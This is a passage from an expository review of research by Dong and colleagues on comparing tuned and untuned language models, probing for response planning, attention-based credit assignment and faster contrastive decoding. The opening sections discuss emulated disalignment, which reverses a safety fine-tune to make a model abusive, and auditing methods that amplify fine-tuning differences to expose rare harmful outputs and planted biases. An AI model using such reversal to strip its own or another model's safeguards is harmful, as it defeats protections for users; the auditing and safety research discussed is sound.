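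Ten thousand steps is still not many for someone who already has the hardware and code. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, and point out that one research dataset on these topics, with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. It should limit emulated disalignment unevenly too. The attack can only draw on what the two models already contain, so a reversed model couldn't supply facts that neither had learned, but it could still be abusive.

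Zhou and colleagues also don't weigh the benefits of open release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list several, including independent checks of developers' claims, safety research that requires access to the weights, and use in places where data cannot leave the premises. They recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. They also accept much of the case for caution. Nobody can recall published weights, so they want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models and to test what a model can do after tampering.

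Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which has an interest in the outcome because it publishes open-weight models. Their example of a careful release is GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then access widened, and the full weights came last. Staging a release gives developers time to find problems and change their minds. It doesn't prevent tampering once the weights are out, so the decision to release them still depends on how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

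### The same difference as an auditing tool

Developers can use the difference between two models to look for faults. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) tested this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 tries. Amplifying the change made by fine-tuning raised the rate to about once in 30. This makes a rare problem easy to find, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in the unamplified model.

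Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate how often a fine-tuned model fails when failures are rare. Like emulated disalignment, which they cite, their method reverses a safety fine-tune. One of their test models had learned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it rarely failed. Reversing the fine-tune by degrees makes failures common enough to count. The researchers then use the probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the degree of reversal, and extrapolate back to the rate with no reversal.

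Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates the researchers measured directly. Each estimate needed about 1,000 labeled answers, whereas measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 directly can take hundreds of thousands. But one extrapolated estimate was about an eighth of the true rate, and another was five times too high. The evidence also comes from a single model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. Reichherzer and colleagues note that anyone who can run the method already has the less safe of the two models. That point is also the best reply to the alarm about emulated disalignment.

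*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares tuned and untuned models without generating any harmful text. It runs both on ordinary web text and lists the tokens that tuning made more likely. For example, a model tuned on documents about baking may assign a higher probability to "cake" even in unrelated passages. In a test on a model with deliberately planted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases. Such a list could give an auditor a useful start, but a clean one would not show that a model is safe.

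### Searching for better responses

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) guides a large model by maximizing the log-probability difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version. The large model's weights stay fixed, so the method is a form of what the survey calls inference guidance. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Dong had a minor part in it. The contribution statement credits Zhou with the idea, the code and most of the early experiments, Zhixuan Liu with help on further tests, and the other authors, including Dong, with feedback.

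The search has to score unfinished responses, which most reward models cannot do reliably. The derivation shows that, for an ideally tuned model, each token's share of the difference equals the change in expected final reward, after subtracting a penalty for diverging from the untuned model. The running total therefore measures how much a partial response has raised this expected reward since the prompt.

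The algorithm, chunk-level beam search, writes a response in chunks of a fixed number of tokens and keeps a few unfinished versions, called beams. With two beams and two continuations each, it might go as follows (the scores are invented):

1. Both beams start empty. The large model writes two chunks for each, and the small models score the four results at +1.2, +0.8, +0.1 and −0.3. The search keeps the best two.
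2. The large model writes two continuations of each survivor, and the small models score each response from its beginning. The continuations of the first survivor score +1.0 and +0.4, and those of the second score +1.9 and +1.3. The search keeps both continuations of the second and abandons the first, even though it was ahead a moment ago.
3. The search repeats this until both remaining responses are complete, then returns the one with the higher score.

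Because the large model generates all the text and the small models only score it, the models can have different vocabularies, and the large model can be a closed one accessed through an API. The response also stays close to what the large model might have generated on its own.

The first experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to guide models of up to 8 billion parameters. In summarization, the search beat the other methods that work without tuning the large model, and nearly matched direct fine-tuning. In writing positive movie reviews, it came second to emulated fine-tuning wherever that method could run. Emulated fine-tuning is an earlier method that adds the small models' difference directly to the large model's token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive review mostly requires changing individual words, while a good summary requires changing longer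 passages. The reward model that graded each task had also produced the preferences used to tune GPT-2, so these tests show that the search can pursue a known goal but are weaker evidence that its outputs would please real people.

AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, is harder. It measures how often a model's answers beat those of gpt-4-turbo, with a correction for length. The researchers used two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, as guides. The table compares the search with best-of-N, which generates the same number of complete responses and picks the one that the small models score highest.

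| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

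The search won all ten comparisons, although the tuned guides themselves had win rates of only 13.2% (Zephyr) and 9.5% (Tulu), so weak models can evidently help stronger ones. But much of the gain in the paper's headline results comes from simply choosing among several answers (best-of-N). With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-N accounts for about 60% of the gain for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4% to 37.9%) and nearly 90% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (16.0% to 20.1%). The remaining half point for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct corresponds to about four of the 805 instructions, too few to mean much.

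The benchmark also uses gpt-4-turbo as both the opponent and the judge, so the search could score well by imitating gpt-4-turbo's style. As a check, the researchers scored the answers with two separate reward models, which rated the search best in most cases. The exception was Llama-2-70B-chat with Tulu as the guide, where both rated emulated fine-tuning higher. None of the paper's experiments tested whether the search makes a model refuse harmful requests.

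The search avoids tuning the large model but uses more compute for every response. With two beams and two continuations, the large model generates about four times as much text as usual, and with four of each about sixteen times, while both small models process every candidate. Closed models add to the compute because they must process the conversation again for each new chunk. The researchers used chunks of 100 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, compared with 30 for the Llama models, so the search had fewer chances to drop a bad start. For a service with many users, tuning the large model once may well be cheaper.

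Later work applied the log-probability difference to safety more directly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) addresses the finding that alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and pre-trained models was about 1.8 early in a response and about 0.5 later on. Penalizing tokens that the pre-trained model favored more than the aligned one kept the models' probabilities apart throughout the response. This method reverses emulated disalignment, and it supports the idea that the difference provides a usable safety signal at every token. But a larger divergence doesn't by itself make an answer safer, and the method has to run two models for each token. Dong's later work on faster contrastive decoding tries to reduce this extra computation.

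## Probing and attention studies of planning in language models

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* that after a language model reads a prompt, and before it writes a word, its internal activations contain information about the whole response. They argue against the common assumption that a model trained to predict only the next token generates text without regard to what comes later. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Zhanhui Zhou proposed the central idea in discussion with Dong, who proposed and ran the experimental tasks.

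### Predicting a response from the prompt

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, at every token. The researchers stored the activations at the end of a prompt, let the model write its response, and recorded a property of that response, such as its length. After repeating this for many prompts, they trained a probe (here a neural network with one hidden layer) to predict the property from the stored activations. They did not change the language model's weights. They used 60% of the examples to train the probe, 20% to choose its size and the layer it reads, and 20% to test it.

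They tried this with six properties:

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response length | Follow an everyday instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a math problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Add an animal to a story | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain, then pick an option | Which of five options |
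| Answer correctness | Answer a difficult exam question | Right or wrong |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a position | Whether the position matches the facts |

The main tests used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their pre-trained versions. For length and reasoning steps, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the pre-trained ones. For the other four properties, the probes beat chance in both kinds of model. They also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately, so they had learned more than the quirks of one dataset.

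To study the effect of model size, the researchers tested response length and character choice on ten chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models gave better predictions, but a large model from one family did not necessarily beat a smaller one from another. The researchers left out answer correctness because the larger models were right too often to provide a balanced set of right and wrong answers.

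For character choice and answer correctness, accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and recovered toward the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model begins with an overview, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the larger plan. A simpler explanation for the recovery, which they partly acknowledge, is that the text written by then contains strong clues. The fall doesn't prove that a plan has faded, since a model can attend to earlier tokens and need not copy the information to each new one.

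Finally, the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The pre-trained models' estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true lengths, even with worked examples in the prompt. The chat models did slightly better, but still much worse than the probes. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their responses than they can report. However, the comparison favors the probes because they were trained on examples labeled with the true lengths.

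### Whether this is planning

Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction from the prompt's activations as evidence of planning. This is weak evidence, because the prompt itself contains clues about the response. For example, a difficult question makes a wrong answer more likely, but it would be strange to say that the model planned the error.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how well such clues predict response length. On grade-school math problems, always guessing the median length of Llama-3.1-8B's responses gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A linear probe reduced the error to 42.3 tokens, and a regression that used only the prompt's length and wording reduced it to 50.5. Simple features of the prompt therefore accounted for half of the probe's improvement over the median guess.

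The result for reasoning steps looks weaker still. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that activations at the start of a model's reasoning did not reliably predict how long the reasoning would be. The correlation was high on two tasks where reasoning length depended on input length, but prediction was poor on a graph problem without that shortcut. The probes in Dong's study may likewise have learned that longer math problems tend to need more steps.

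Another complication is that some scores may depend partly on activations from the middle of a response, because the researchers added examples with responses cut off partway and kept each one in the same training, validation or test set as its original. The experiment that tracked accuracy during generation avoids this problem for character choice and answer correctness, because it reports accuracy at the starting point separately.

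The study also used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt had only one response to predict. Chat services often sample from the probabilities instead, so the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging over about ten samples, or training probes to predict a range of outcomes. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses to each math prompt. The responses typically varied by about 35 tokens, which is the lowest error possible when predicting from the prompt alone. Their probe closed 69% of the gap between the error from guessing the median and that minimum, so the finding doesn't depend on greedy decoding, at least for length.

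The larger gap is in causal evidence, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Dong and colleagues call the link between the probed activations and the output a primary challenge for future work. Researchers can test this link by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether language models use rhyme information stored at the line break of a couplet. If the first line ends in "fright", the researchers replace the activations at the line break with those from a version ending in "fear". If the second line then rhymes with "fear", the model was using the information stored there. Probes found such information in the largest model of each of three families. But of 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme often, in 67% of trials when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer.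 The rate for the other 13 was between 0% and 7%. Most of them did change their rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at the rhyme word itself, so they apparently retrieved the rhyme from that word when they needed it. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

This shows that a successful probe is not enough to establish planning, though it doesn't refute Dong's results, which concern other properties. Some researchers now include causation in the definition of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if an internal feature represents a later token and subtracting that feature changes what the model goes on to write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also use a causal definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.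 In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they found that planning increased with size, as Dong's probes had suggested, but the models seldom planned far ahead.

Of the six properties, length has the best causal evidence. Merzouk and colleagues found that adding their probe's direction to the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B made the model's responses longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. They tested this on one model and one dataset, using a layer chosen after trying three. The result shows that the direction can control length, though the model may not normally rely on it.

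The encoded length is also not a fixed plan. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider. But the probe may only have learned that more text tends to follow that word.

### Uses that need only prediction

Most applications that Dong and colleagues propose would work even if the activations had no causal role. A company could use predicted lengths to allocate computing power or show users a progress estimate. If a probe predicted a wrong answer, the system could stop early or look up more information. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), on detecting boilerplate responses, cites the work as a foundation for predicting what a response will be like before generating it.

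Early warnings would need testing on realistic traffic, because the correctness probes were trained and tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and real use is rarely so balanced. Suppose a probe catches 70% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 30% of right ones. On a balanced set, 70% of its warnings would be correct. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would give 70 correct warnings and 270 false ones, so about one warning in five would be correct.

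Dong and colleagues also warn that probes expose part of a model's internal decision-making, which could compromise privacy when the model handles sensitive data. They ask developers to weigh this risk against the benefits before using probes for monitoring.

### Attention as a guide to important tokens

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, an October 2025 paper with Dong as second author, looks for structure in a model's reasoning as the model generates text. When a model processes a token, each attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and the ones before it. The researchers sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they attended on average, then defined one measure for the heads with the shortest average distance and another for those with the longest.

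Windowed average attention distance measures how far back the short-range heads look from a given token:

WAADₜ = Σₛ Aₜ,ₛ min(t − s, W).

Here Aₜ,ₛ is the average weight that these heads give to position s when processing position t, and W, usually 10, caps the distance. Suppose a token puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token, 0.2 on the token three places back and 0.1 on the token 40 places back. Its score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.3. Scores tend to rise at the start of a new phrase and fall within it.

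Future attention influence is the average attention a token receives from the long-range heads at positions roughly 10 to 100 tokens ahead. Tokens with high scores often belong to important definitions, intermediate results and decisions.

The researchers describe a "preplan-and-anchor" rhythm, in which the model attends to earlier text to prepare a new step and then writes an anchor, a token that later tokens keep attending to. The pattern is real but inconsistent. Peaks in future influence coincided with or followed peaks in attention distance 52.5% of the time, compared with 36.9% expected by chance.

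To test whether anchors matter, the researchers replaced a token with another likely candidate in 70 math problems and let the model continue. They measured the overlap between the old and new continuations as the number of content words in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-influence tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-influence ones. Changing the high-influence tokens had the larger effect in 87.14% of trials.

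This is good evidence that the measure finds consequential words. But the researchers changed the text, not the attention mechanism, so the test can't show that attention makes those words consequential. Replacing a key number in a solution would probably change the rest of the solution no matter how the model worked. The paper says that the anchors causally govern the model's planning, but later says, more cautiously, that attention maps are not complete causal accounts of reasoning.

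The practical use is in reinforcement learning, where the model usually gets one reward for a correct final answer and training gives every token in the response equal credit. The researchers multiplied the credit or blame for selected tokens by 1.5. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and an 8-billion-parameter model's average scores on five math benchmarks.

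| Tokens given extra weight | Countdown | Math benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Tokens the model was least sure of | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| Anchor tokens | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| Preplan and anchor tokens combined | 63.1 | 43.2 |

When the combined method favored the lowest-ranked tokens instead, its math average fell to 32.5, below that of ordinary training. The choice of tokens therefore affects performance, whether or not "planning" is the right word for what happens at them.

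### Choosing prompts and generating text faster

Dong's two 2026 papers are about improving model output or producing it more efficiently. The first, in the Findings of ACL 2026, studies programs that rewrite prompts to improve a model's answers. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Zhichen Dong*, these programs are unreliable because some tasks need caution and others need variety. The proposed method uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. The method picks high-entropy prompts for creative tasks and low-entropy prompts for conservative ones. It requires no training and works on closed models. The researchers report consistent improvements over other methods, but low entropy only shows that a model's answers agree, not that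 they are correct.

The other paper, presented at EMNLP 2026, returns to comparing two models' output probabilities. In contrastive decoding, a strong "expert" model and a weaker "amateur" both score each possible next token:

log π_CD = (1 + α) log π_expert − α log π_amateur − log Z.

A larger α puts more weight on the difference between them, and Z is again the normalizing term. This can improve the text, but running both models is slow.

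Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, speed up contrastive decoding with speculative decoding. A small, fast drafter proposes five tokens, and the large models check them all at once. The system accepts proposals up to the first rejection, where it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. This procedure keeps the output probabilities the same as in ordinary contrastive decoding, so a poor drafter slows decoding without reducing output quality.

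Earlier methods used the amateur as the drafter. Liu and colleagues use a much smaller drafter that imitates only the expert, and use the amateur only for checking. Training drafters to also imitate the contrast produced longer accepted runs in only one of four settings, and by less than 1%. The contrast was usually small compared with the drafter's errors.

On a test with Llama-3 models, ordinary contrastive decoding took about 10.8 milliseconds per token. Each round of the new method took about 3.2 milliseconds for drafting and 12.4 for checking, and produced an average of 2.44 tokens, or one every 6.4 milliseconds. These timings imply a speedup of 1.70 times, but the measured speedup was 1.50. Across the main experiments with greedy decoding, the average speedup ranged from 1.65 to 1.95 times. Contrast still adds considerable time. With α set to zero on grade-school math, the method ran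 1.75 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding, while the expert and the same drafter without an amateur ran 2.55 times as fast.
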